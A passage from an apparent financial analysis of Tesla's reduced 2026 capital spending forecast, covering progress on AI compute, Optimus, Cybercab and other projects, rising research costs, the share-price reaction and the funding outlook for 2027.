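Terafab is an even less likely source of savings because Tesla had not publicly committed any money to it. The cut is also weak evidence about AI5, since most spending on that chip falls outside capex.

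### What the money had produced

By autumn Tesla had opened several production lines, but most were still far from full output.

| Project | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI training | 400 megawatts of computing planned by the end of the year |
| Optimus | Production started in Fremont; ground broken on a second site in Texas |
| Cybercab | Line in Texas with capacity for more than 125,000 a year; cars carrying Robotaxi passengers in Austin since 3 September |
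| Semi | Production started on the high-volume line in Nevada |
| Batteries | Lithium and cathode refineries running in Texas; cell factory under construction near Berlin |
| Research chip factory | Under construction in Austin, with equipment on order |

The 400 megawatts would power a large training system, with about 200,000 processors if each needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. Tesla kept this target when it cut the budget, which suggests that training computers were not the main thing it postponed.

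Tesla is far from producing Optimus robots at the capacity it has installed. It told shareholders that its current manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, but Musk said the Fremont line would take at least a year to reach its planned rate of 20,000 robots a week. In July he had explained that almost every part of the robot is new and that many had no existing suppliers, so Tesla had to find companies willing to make them or make them itself.

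Tesla spent more on research even as it cut its capital spending forecast. Research and development cost $2.76 billion in the third quarter, 苏 reports, 69% more than a year earlier and 42% more than in the first quarter of 2026. Operating income fell 56% to $718 million.

Operating income fell by about $0.9 billion from a year earlier, but it would have grown if research spending had not risen by about $1.1 billion. Revenue was flat at $28.05 billion, while Tesla's overall gross margin rose from 18% to 19.6%, which added about $0.4 billion to gross profit.

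Higher research spending is some evidence that Tesla was still interested in AI, but it is weaker than it looks because the total includes depreciation on data-centre computers that Tesla bought earlier.

### Why the shares fell again, and 2027

Tesla's shares rose 2% in after-hours trading on 21 October because of the unexpectedly strong cash flow, then fell to a 2% loss. They were down 5% before the market opened the next morning. Investors had also sold the shares in April, when Tesla raised the budget.

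The two reactions are less contradictory than they seem. Tesla's shares traded at 188 times the earnings analysts expected over the following year, compared with less than seven times for Ford, so most of Tesla's value depends on products that earn little or nothing today. Suppose future profits from Robotaxis and robots account for $1 trillion of Tesla's market value of about $1.5 trillion. If investors want a return of 8% a year, delaying those profits by three months would reduce that $1 trillion by about $19 billion, almost four times Tesla's budget cut.

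Haris Khurshid, the investment chief of Karobaar Capital, wanted to know whether Tesla had only shifted spending from one quarter to another or whether its projects were progressing much more slowly than expected. He said lower capital spending was good news only if it did not reduce future growth.

Tesla had not published a dollar forecast for 2027 by early December. Taneja said capex would keep growing, which implies more than $20 billion in 2027, and J.P. Morgan expected increases in both 2027 and 2028. At the pace of the first nine months of 2026, Tesla's operations would generate about $20 billion in cash a year, though a working capital gain in the third quarter raised that figure.

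Tesla could cover a 2027 budget of $25 billion or even $30 billion from the $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. It would be more likely to need the $30 billion of borrowing if it also had to pay for a large share of Terafab. The end of the merger talks in December meant Tesla could not draw on SpaceX's larger cash reserves, but it also removed one possible reason for Tesla to limit its own spending.
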